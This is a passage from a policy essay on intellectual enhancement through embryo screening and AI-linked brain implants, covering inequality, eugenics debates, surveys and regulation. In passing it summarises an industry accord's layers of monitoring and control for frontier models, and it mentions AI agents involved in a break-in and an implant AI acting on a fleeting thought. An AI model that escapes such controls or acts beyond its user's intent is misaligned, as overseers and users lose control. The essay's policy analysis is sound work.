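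People who want to remain unenhanced could lose out even if nobody mistreats them. *From Chance to Choice* (2000), by Buchanan and three colleagues, argues that every society organises work and public life around certain abilities, and that this choice determines who counts as disabled. Dyslexia, for example, was not a handicap before writing existed. If employers come to assume that everyone has a fast link to an AI, someone without one would become disabled without having changed at all.

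Unenhanced people would have a better claim to keep some way of voting, banking, seeing a doctor and earning a living without a brain implant than to demand that everybody else stay unenhanced. People who can't read couldn't reasonably demand an end to writing either. Adults can at least speak for themselves on this, but children have no say in whether their parents screen embryos. Whether or not they were screened, they can't change the result later.

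### Equal rights among unequal minds

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama thinks equality is at risk. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that people have equal rights because they share a human essence, which matters more than their differences in looks, talent or intelligence. He calls this essence "Factor X" and says it comes from reason, emotion and moral choice working together, not from any single trait. Since nobody can say which parts are essential, he argues, changing any of them might destroy the basis of equal rights. He also asks what rights people would claim if they became far superior, and what rights everyone else would keep.

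Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that liberal societies already give equal rights to people of very unequal ability. Von Neumann, for example, had one vote, the same as his neighbours in Princeton. Buchanan adds that moral status depends on meeting a threshold. Anyone who can understand reasons and answer for their actions has full status, and being better at these things doesn't give them more.

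He accepts that enhanced and unenhanced people could still end up with different legal rights. Societies let people make certain decisions only if they are competent, which is why children can't sign contracts. Enhanced people might design contracts, or whole political systems, that nobody else could understand, and then declare everyone else incompetent.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar is less confident about the threshold. Mice have more moral status than rocks, and people have more than mice, so he sees some reason to expect that a sufficiently enhanced being would have more than people. It might then be right to sacrifice ordinary people to save such beings in an emergency, so he concludes that nobody should create them.

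In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), Agar accepts moderate enhancement but objects to radical enhancement, which takes abilities far beyond what any human can now do. He argues that much of what people value depends on being roughly the sort of creature they are. For example, crowds watch human sprinters even though any car is faster. A person who became thousands of times more capable might stop caring about their old friendships and ambitions, and so could lose what made their life worth living. A supporter of radical enhancement could answer that adults also outgrow what they loved as children and rarely regret it, though growing up doesn't usually end all of a person's friendships at once.

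The size of the gain matters to this debate. With an average gain of 6 points, a randomly chosen screened child would outscore a randomly chosen unscreened one 61 percent of the time, which hardly makes screened children a separate kind of being. At 30 points, the figure is 92 percent, and with Hsu's hypothetical gain of 900, the two groups would not overlap at all. Fukuyama and Agar are therefore right to worry about the minds the boldest transhumanists predict, but their arguments have much less force against anything parents can buy now.

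Believing that some people are superior could do harm even if the real difference were small. Racism has caused enormous harm even though no race is superior to another. Martschenko and Trejo fear that people will see screened children as inherently better, and that others will face low expectations and discrimination.

### Designing children

The political philosopher Michael Sandel objects to enhancement even if everyone could have it. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argues that parents should accept children as gifts rather than as products of their own will. Arthur Zey, a technology worker, chose his son from six embryos after Herasight screened them. He says in Al Majalla's article that this was in some ways "just like another product to manage". He and his husband mainly hoped their son would live a long life, which most parents would understand, but the comparison to a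 product is what worries Sandel.

Sandel also argues that letting parents design their children could weaken solidarity. Successful people have some reason to help others if they know their talents came by luck. If parents choose those talents, the successful may think they deserve their success and that less fortunate people should blame their parents. He compares this to health insurance, in which people share risks partly because nobody knows who will fall ill. If people knew their genetic future, the healthy would leave and the shared system would collapse.

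In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas considers genetic design from the child's point of view. A child can argue with its upbringing and reject its parents' plans as it grows up, but it can't argue with a genetic programme. Someone who learns that another person designed them may no longer see themselves as the author of their own life, or as their designer's equal. Habermas makes an exception for preventing serious disease, since doctors can assume the child would have agreed.

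The usual reply to the objection that children can't consent to genetic selection is that nobody chooses their own genes. This reply is especially strong for embryo selection, which changes no DNA, because the child would not exist if the parents had chosen a different embryo. But it doesn't address how parents behave afterwards. James Tabery, a bioethicist at the University of Utah, told NPR that parents might ask why a child whose intelligence they had paid for wasn't doing well at school. If screened children had an average IQ of 106, about a quarter would score below 96, so many parents could be in this position.

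### The charge of eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving humanity by influencing who has children. American states later sterilised more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 and murdered many disabled people. Fabo (2026) argues in *Reproductive Tech That Promises Smart Babies Is Peddling Soft Eugenics* that companies now sell the old idea that some kinds of people are better than others, without needing a government to force anyone.

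Defenders answer that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. Agar's *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) argues for letting parents choose according to their own values, with no official idea of the best child. Julian Savulescu goes further and argues that parents have a moral reason to pick the embryo with the best expected life. The venture capitalist Delian Asparouhov, whose firm has invested in fertility start-ups, argues in Al Majalla's article that "if this is eugenics, then so is Hinge", a dating app, because everyone selects genes when choosing a partner.

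Parental choice is a strong reply to the comparison with forced sterilisation but a weaker one to Fabo, because private choices can all push in the same direction when one company ranks the embryos and another advertises the "best" baby. If fewer people are born with a disability, those who are may get less support and face more suspicion that their parents should have prevented their birth. Asparouhov's comparison with Hinge also leaves out that people there are choosing someone to love for their own sake, and that the other person can say no.

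Doctors and patients seem to view screening embryos for diseases differently from screening them for other traits. In interviews for *Eugenics and polygenic embryo screening*, 27 fertility specialists and 26 IVF patients were more likely to regard screening for traits as eugenic.

### What people would choose

A 2026 survey in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* suggests that this distinction weakens when people have to make a decision. Awad, Colombatto and colleagues, in *Public perceptions of polygenic testing and embryo selection for non-medical traits*, asked 735 American adults which traits they would test embryos for. Another 732 saw genetic information about pairs of embryos and chose between them. *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits*, from the Uehiro Oxford Institute, gives the results by trait.

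| Trait | Would test for it | Drop in an embryo's chance of being chosen if its risk was above average |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 79% | 40 percentage points |
| Low IQ | 65% | 32 points |
| Antisocial behaviour | 58% | 36 points |
| Impaired vision | 55% | 19 points |

People were less willing to ask about IQ than about heart disease, but once they had the information, they used it almost as much. They also cared more about IQ than about eyesight, even though eyesight is a medical matter. A survey of 623 Chinese adults found the same pattern. D'Agostino had a similar experience when she imagined report cards for two embryos of her own. She chose in seconds, and the choice began to bother her only later.

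The choices were hypothetical, and the information looked equally reliable for every trait, although real predictions of behaviour are much weaker. The questions were about avoiding a low IQ, so the answers provide little evidence about demand for genius. Savulescu, the senior author, has defended embryo selection for decades, but the journal approved the methods and planned analysis before the team collected any data. The team also reported that two of its seven hypotheses had failed.

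Demand for high intelligence may be lower, though far from negligible. In a 2023 survey in *Science*, 43 percent of respondents said they would screen embryos to improve a child's chance of getting into an elite university, if screening were safe and free. Progress Educational Trust reports that 58 percent had no moral objection to screening embryos for medical or other traits, and 41 percent had no moral objection to editing them.

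These opinions are easy to shift. Medical Xpress (2024) describes a survey in which approval of screening was 28 percentage points lower among people who first read a list of concerns, including unequal access and pressure to take part. Politicians on either side can probably find a survey that shows public support for their position.

### Cheap AI and the people who own it

Cheap AI could narrow the gaps that genetic enhancement would widen. Suppose one person answers 70 percent of questions correctly and another answers 60 percent, and both then get an AI that is right 99 percent of the time. If the first person corrects half of the AI's mistakes, the second corrects a quarter, and neither changes a correct answer, they score 99.5 and 99.25 percent. The gap between them shrinks from ten points to a quarter of a point. In trials of real systems, AI has narrowed gaps mainly on routine work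 and has sometimes widened them on harder tasks.

The levelling also requires both people to have the same AI. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, Fable scores 65 on the intelligence index, against a median of 40 for comparable models, and its tokens cost four times the median price. Having a better AI subscription could easily matter more at work than having six more IQ points.

If the AI supplies nearly all of the answer, neither person's ability is worth much to an employer, and more of the income can go to whoever owns the AI. Competition may pass some of that income on to customers, as Anthropic's price cut did, but suppliers can also take it back. OpenAI recently reduced the usage included in new $200 subscriptions without lowering the price, and attributed the change to more efficient models. Anthropic says on its pricing page that it can change its prices and plans at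 its discretion. Someone with an implant may need another operation to switch to a competitor, unlike someone using a laptop.

The discoveries of 2026 show how much more the owner of an AI model can do with it than a customer can. At Fable's list price for output tokens, the 14 million tokens that Claude used to find its 3-SAT method would cost about $560, which many people could afford, and the 130 billion that OpenAI's agents used on Navier–Stokes would cost about $5.2 million. But Anthropic and OpenAI both used internal models, so no customer could have bought the same work. The companies also decided which problems the models worked on and who learned the results first.

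AI ownership therefore looks like a bigger source of inequality than embryo screening for at least the next few decades. Screening the embryos for every American IVF birth would add about 330 children a year with an IQ above 145, who would start their careers in the 2050s. By comparison, OpenAI assembled 10,000 agents in a few days. If AI progress stalled for a generation, genetics would matter more, especially if lab-grown eggs made repeated selection possible.

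Factory owners always needed workers, who had bargaining power because they could strike. Owning a powerful AI reduces that dependence. If companies no longer need a human partner to get the work done, enhanced workers will lose their bargaining power along with everyone else.

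## Which rules apply and which could be added

No country has a law written for hybrids, so several regulators would each deal with one part. Suppose that Ruth, the chemist from the earlier example, is healthy and wants to buy her implant system in California in December 2026. The system consists of an implant that reads signals from her brain and can stimulate it, an app on her phone, and a frontier AI model in a data centre. One company makes the implant and the app and rents the model from another.

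### Approving the implant

The FDA could regulate the company's implant even if the company called it an enhancement. Under American law, an implant is a medical device if its maker intends it to affect any function of the body, whether or not the user is ill. The FDA mostly leaves low-risk wellness products alone, which helps companies that sell brain-wave headbands, but that policy excludes implants.

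Ruth's implant would probably need premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a staff paper from a national biotechnology commission, puts that review at 12 to 18 months after the company applies. In September 2026, no implantable BCI was on sale in the United States, while China had approved one in March.

The FDA has to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. A man with ALS who can no longer speak has a great deal to gain. Ruth runs the same risk of bleeding and infection but has no illness for the implant to relieve. The agency's guidance on implanted BCIs, dated May 2021 on the FDA's *Neurological Devices* page, is for patients with paralysis or amputation. The FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices* describes an easier route for devices that few people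 need, but the device must be for a disease or condition that affects no more than 8,000 Americans.

The law doesn't rule out enhancement, since the FDA has approved breast implants for healthy women. But the effect of a breast implant is plainly visible, whereas nobody has shown that a brain implant makes a healthy person think better.

Ruth might get her implant sooner through off-label use. American law lets doctors use an approved device for conditions other than the one the FDA considered, although the company may not advertise it for them. For example, the FDA approved Botox in 1989 for eye muscle disorders, and doctors were using it to smooth wrinkles long before the agency approved that use in 2002. Silverman notes that Neuralink's current trial would not automatically lead to permission to sell. But if permission came in about 2030, a willing surgeon could operate on healthy customers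 some five years before a separate trial in healthy adults was likely to finish. The surgeon would still need a hospital and an insurer to agree, and a court might decide that wanting to think faster is not a "condition".

The AI model could escape FDA review altogether. *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* (Shryock, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the agency let patients in Paradromics' trial connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate approval of each device. That is sensible for a paralysed person who wants to use an ordinary computer. But if the FDA reviews only the implant and the software that turns brain signals into commands, and treats everything else as the user's own computer, a company could put a frontier model there and replace it twice a year.

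If the company made the model part of the device, it would need approval for any change that affected safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 companies have been able to get planned changes approved in advance, but nobody can describe what a model that doesn't exist yet will be able to do. The company therefore has a good reason to formally define the device as excluding the AI, however closely the AI works with Ruth's brain.

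European device law covers some brain stimulators even when they have no medical purpose, but an implant that only reads a healthy person's brain doesn't clearly fit the law's list of products without a medical purpose.

### Rules for the AI model

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. Its main national policy is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

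1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

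The companies later agreed that each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold its first board review. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the White House announced no way of enforcing it.

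None of the four layers deals with implants, genes or human enhancement. The accord would apply to Ruth's product only through the model it uses, and only if one of the six companies had made that model. Musk signed for his AI business, but Neuralink is not a party.

A separate voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models dates from August 2026, but the government has kept it private, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. In September, a coalition asked the president to release it, in a letter published by ARI (2026), an AI policy group. Until he does, Ruth can't find out whether it covers a model connected to a brain.

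A 2025 California law requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. A model that slowly changed what Ruth wanted would fall far below that threshold.

The European Union's AI Act addresses the problem more directly. It bans AI that uses subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and its preamble cites brain-computer interfaces as one way this could happen. It also bans systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

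Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. Stricter duties for AI in medical devices have not yet taken effect. They were originally due to apply in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year.

Those stricter duties include human oversight. A person must be able to understand the system's limits, resist trusting it too much and shut it down. This works for a radiologist looking at a screen. In an implanted hybrid, Ruth would oversee a system that also affects how she thinks, so her judgement would no longer be an independent check.

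### Brain data and mental integrity

The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, would cover the hospital's records of Ruth's surgery, but it often doesn't apply to a technology company that deals directly with customers. Since 2024, at least four states (Colorado, California, Montana and Connecticut) have added neural data to their privacy laws, but their definitions differ significantly.

In California, Ruth could ask the company to show her its recordings, delete them and limit their use. But the state's definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from other kinds of information. If the AI worked out from her questions that she was depressed, that conclusion would not count as neural data, although other privacy rules might cover it. Colorado's category for neural data covers only data used to identify people, and a company that used Ruth's signals to run her implant could argue that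 it wasn't identifying anyone. Connecticut's definition leaves out data from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord.

The MIND Act, a federal bill, would order the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and recommend a framework within a year. Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Edward Markey introduced it in September 2025. The bill would not itself restrict what companies can do, so it wouldn't settle these differences soon. Europe's data protection law treats health data as sensitive and lets people demand copies of their data or have it deleted, but it doesn't mention neural data by name.

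Chile went further in 2021, when it amended its constitution to require special legal protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had campaigned for the change, later bought a headset from the American company Emotiv. The headset measures brain waves through the scalp, and Emotiv kept his recordings on its servers. He could not export them without a paid licence. In August 2023 the Supreme Court ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

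The Emotiv ruling shows that a right to mental integrity can have practical effect against a foreign company. A similar ruling would help Ruth less if the company had already trained a model on her signals, since deleting the recordings doesn't remove what the model learned from them.

The broadest set of principles is UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025. It came into force on 12 November, according to Smedley (2025), but is not legally binding. A guide to the text by three national UNESCO commissions lists several provisions that bear on hybrids. Workers must be able to opt in freely and opt out at any time, employers may not use neural data for purposes workers haven't agreed to, and nobody should use neurotechnology to improve the performance of healthy children.

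Under UNESCO's recommendation, governments should also ban direct or indirect pressure to use enhancement, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. The hardest decision is left to each country, which should determine which enhancements are acceptable, which are off limits and which need strict conditions. The United States announced in 2025 that it would leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

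### Who pays for the harm

Suppose an electrode causes bleeding in Ruth's brain. If the FDA gave the implant premarket approval, she may have little chance of winning a claim that its design was unsafe. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court decided that such approval blocks most state-law claims that would hold the maker to a different standard. Ruth could still sue the company if it had departed from the approved design, or the surgeon for negligence.

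Her position is less predictable if the AI causes the harm, for instance by sending the resignation letter she thought of for half a second. Courts haven't decided whether an AI service is a product, like a ladder, or something closer to advice. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but the parties later settled. Duball reports that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Duball also reports that the plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face break-in argue that OpenAI can't defend itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

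The implant maker could blame the model, the model's owner could blame how the implant maker used it, and both could say that the command came from Ruth's brain. Erler and Müller want manufacturers to be liable when a device malfunctions and the user is clearly not responsible. That would help with an obvious fault, but a device that carries out an unwanted impulse may be working as designed.

The European Union's new product liability directive will resolve some of this. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Makers can be liable for defects introduced by updates, and courts can presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm, but it would probably not cover a change of ambition that left Ruth healthy but made her a different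 person from the one who bought the implant.

### An embryo chosen or edited for intelligence

The same child would be legal in one country and the result of a crime in another.

| Country | Choosing an embryo by predicted IQ | Implanting an embryo edited for intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal law forbids it. | The FDA may not consider an application. |
| United Kingdom | Clinics may test only for purposes the law allows, which don't include IQ. | A crime, with up to ten years in prison |
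| Germany | A crime, with up to a year in prison | A crime, with up to five years in prison for altering the DNA |

American laboratories have to show that they read DNA accurately, but not that a score predicts intelligence. The FDA issued a rule extending its oversight to tests that laboratories develop for their own use, but a federal court in Texas struck it down in March 2025. Martschenko and Trejo think the lack of rules explains why the leading embryo-selection companies are American.

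The American limit on editing is stricter but less secure, because it lapses unless Congress renews it each year. Since December 2015, a clause in the annual budget has stopped the FDA from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2019 a House subcommittee dropped the clause, and the full committee restored it within weeks.

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates the use of embryos in Britain. Clinics may test embryos for serious inherited conditions and for a few other purposes, such as finding a tissue match for a sick sibling. In December 2025, The Guardian reported that some British patients had got around these limits by using data protection law to obtain their embryos' raw genetic data and sending it to Herasight in America, which ranked the embryos by predicted IQ and other traits. The HFEA says clinics must not choose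 embryos on this basis, but a clinic may not know why a couple asks for a particular embryo.

German law allows genetic testing of embryos only when there is a high risk of serious hereditary disease, miscarriage or stillbirth, and an ethics commission approves the test. Germany thus restricts the test itself, while Britain has trouble controlling what patients do with data from lawful tests.

### The power of the pair

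Suppose Ruth's product passes every check. The FDA finds the implant safe for her, the AI company's auditor finds the company's controls on the model adequate, and she consents to the use of her data. Even then, no one has been required to assess what Ruth can now do to other people.

Fertility law has a similar gap. Where it allows selection, its rules cover the parents and the future child, but no regulator has to consider what happens if one group keeps selecting for generations.

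The nearest existing check on a human-AI pair is an uplift study, which compares what people can do with and without AI. Active Site ran one with biology novices. A regulator could adapt the method for implants by testing three groups of expert chemists: one without AI, one with AI on a screen and one with the same AI through an implant.

If the chemists with implants did no better than those with screens, the implant would need medical and privacy rules but no special rule about power. This result is likely today, since no implant is faster than a good keyboard. Governments worried about very powerful hybrids should then start with the people who already use frontier AI at a desk, because a rule aimed only at implants would miss nearly all of them.

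Such a test would have to be repeated whenever the supplier changed the model. Device regulators are used to products that stay much the same for years, but Ruth would receive 44 model updates between the ages of 40 and 62.

### Comparing the options

| Option | Aim | Main cost | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Allow only qualified surgeons and tested combinations of implant and AI | Delay, and expense that favours large companies | Surgeons use a medical implant off-label. |
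| Moratorium | Learn about harms before they spread | Patients also wait if the ban is too broad | Work moves abroad, or the ban ends with nothing learned. |
| Public provision | Give poorer people access | Very high for fertility treatment, much lower for AI | People come under pressure to accept what is free. |
| Limits on the implant's AI | Keep decisions with the person | A slower hybrid | Users approve requests without reading them. |
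| Rights to disconnect and refuse | Let people leave or never join | Employers and public services have to keep alternatives | Someone who depends on the device can't afford to leave. |
| Continued support | Protect users when a company closes | Money that companies can't use for research | The fund runs out, or nobody can maintain the software. |
| International agreement | Stop countries from undercutting each other | Years of negotiation | Important countries stay out. |

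Mitochondrial donation in Britain shows what strict licensing can achieve. The technique replaces faulty DNA in the parts of the cell that produce energy, so girls born from it can pass the change on. Parliament allowed it in 2015, and the fertility regulator, the HFEA, licensed one clinic and considers every patient's case. The clinic's team reported the first eight babies in July 2025. Ten years is slow, but patients got a treatment and researchers could follow the children.

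Erler and Müller suggest licensing surgeons and certifying implants for enhancement as well as for therapy. These rules would do little about power or manipulation unless they also covered the AI.

A moratorium makes most sense for heritable editing. In 2025 three international organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year pause. Visscher and colleagues don't expect large-scale editing to be possible for about 30 years, so a pause would do little to delay gains in intelligence, though families with a rare disease might miss out on a benefit if the technique became safe sooner. A ban on all brain implants would be much worse, because paralysed people already benefit from them.

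The cost of providing intellectual enhancement publicly depends almost entirely on the kind of enhancement. Offering embryo selection for every American baby would require about 3.6 million IVF cycles a year. At $15,000 to $20,000 each, they would cost $54 billion to $72 billion, even if every cycle succeeded. By comparison, the National Institutes of Health spends about $48 billion a year on all medical research. Giving the same number of 18-year-olds a $20-a-month AI plan for a year would cost about $860 million, so a government that wants to spread intellectual advantage should start with AI.

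Limits on the AI part could include bans on advertising through the implant, changing the user's mood without permission, and acting without confirmation. Confirming every action, though, could take too much of the user's time. If Ruth's AI takes 500 actions an hour and she spends five seconds confirming each, she spends 42 minutes of every hour on it and will soon stop reading the requests. If only the 25 actions that spend money, contact other people or can't be undone need her approval, she spends about two minutes. The rule also has to apply wherever the AI runs, or the company will avoid it by moving the AI from the implant to the phone.

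A right to refuse has a precedent. Since 2006 Wisconsin has banned requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted, with a penalty of up to $10,000 a day. American law also stops most employers from asking for genetic information, which would protect workers who were never screened as embryos. Neither rule prevents a firm from promoting whoever gets the most done, and a rule that did would be hard to write.

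The right to disconnect is only useful if the person can still function afterwards. Regulators could require a basic mode that works without the AI, and regular tests in which the user spends time in that mode. They could also give users the right to keep an old model after a new one arrives, but only for a year or two, because old models eventually become insecure.

When an implant company closes, its users have little legal protection. Saver and Saver (2026), in *Neural Implants*, call this danger "abandonment" and find that injury law, contracts and research rules offer only limited help. They recommend money held in escrow, common technical standards so that another company can take over, and a registry of implants. If support costs $2,000 per user each year and is promised for ten years, a company has to set aside about $20,000 per user, or $100 million for 5,000 users. That would strain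 a start-up's finances, but the alternative is to leave the cost with people whose implants have stopped working, as happened to some users of Second Sight's retinal implant.

Support is the easiest option to defend, because it works whether implants turn out to be revolutionary or disappointing. Saver and Saver propose it, and they also warn that rules singling out neural implants could discourage useful development.

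Competition between countries is an obstacle to any international agreement. NSCEB wants America to approve BCIs faster because it fears that China will take the lead in medicine, AI training data and military uses such as controlling swarms of drones. Countries that think this way are unlikely to give up military implants. They might still agree on safety reporting, support for abandoned patients and a ban on forced implantation, since they would lose little advantage by doing so.

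The Oviedo Convention, a European treaty of 1997, forbids editing that aims to alter a descendant's genome. France is bound by it. Britain and Germany never signed it, but both ban such editing under their own laws.

### The case for leaving it to individuals

Many transhumanists would reject most of this. They would argue that Ruth's brain belongs to her, and that societies let adults climb Everest, have cosmetic surgery and join the army. They would add that governments are bad at judging what makes a mind better, and that the officials behind the twentieth century's eugenic laws were sure they knew.

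Delay does harm too, although the victims are harder to see. According to NSCEB, a new treatment for a neurological condition has a 5.9 percent chance of reaching FDA approval from the first phase of trials, and approval takes 11.1 years on average. Each additional rule could lengthen that wait. A ban would also stop early volunteers from producing the evidence that everyone else needs.

These are good reasons to let an informed adult accept a surgical risk. They don't justify letting a company hide the evidence, keep her data or leave her without support, because a choice made under those conditions isn't well informed. They are also weaker when someone else bears the risk. A child can't agree to an edited genome, and Ruth's neighbours haven't agreed to whatever she and the AI might do together.

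Embryo selection is a harder case because the expected gain is small, nobody changes any DNA, and the parents will raise the child. Requiring companies to prove their claims would address the clearest abuse and leave the decision with the family. The German and British bans rest on a broader objection to ranking embryos by ordinary traits, and better evidence about accuracy would not resolve that objection.

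### Going abroad

A ban at home has limited effect if the service is for sale elsewhere. In 2016 an American doctor, John Zhang, announced the birth of a boy after a form of mitochondrial donation that the FDA would not have allowed. His team made the embryo in New York and transferred it to the mother in Mexico, where Zhang said there were "no rules". The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Preventive, the embryo-editing start-up, had considered working in the United Arab Emirates. British couples can have their embryos ranked just by sending a file abroad.

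Prosecuting parents when they come home would be a poor policy because it would also punish the child and encourage families to hide the medical history that doctors need. Governments can more easily act against local clinics that take commissions for referring patients, and against companies that advertise banned services.

A government has more control over implants than over embryos. Ruth could have the operation abroad, but she would bring back a device that needs repairs, updates and a connection to an AI. Her own country could regulate that connection through the few companies that run frontier models. It should still treat her if the implant becomes infected, however she got it.

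### A checklist for policymakers

1. Does the rule cover the AI as well as the implant, even when the AI runs on a phone or in a data centre?
2. Has anyone independent compared people who use the implant with people who use the same AI on a screen? If the implant gives no extra advantage, any rule about power should cover both groups.
3. Which changes to the AI require a new test, and who can stop an update?
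4. Can the user turn off the AI, keep the basic functions of the implant and still do their job?
5. Who pays for repairs or removal if the company closes, and is that money out of its creditors' reach?
6. Can the user see, move and delete neural data, including conclusions the AI has drawn from it? What happens to models already trained on it?
7. Who is liable if the implant and the AI each work as designed but cause harm together?
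8. Can workers, soldiers and students refuse without losing their position?
9. For embryos, has the company shown that its score works between siblings and for the parents' ancestry, and published enough for outsiders to check?
10. What will people do if the service is legal in a neighbouring country, and will they still get medical care when they return?
11. On what date will the rule expire unless new evidence supports it, and who is collecting that evidence?
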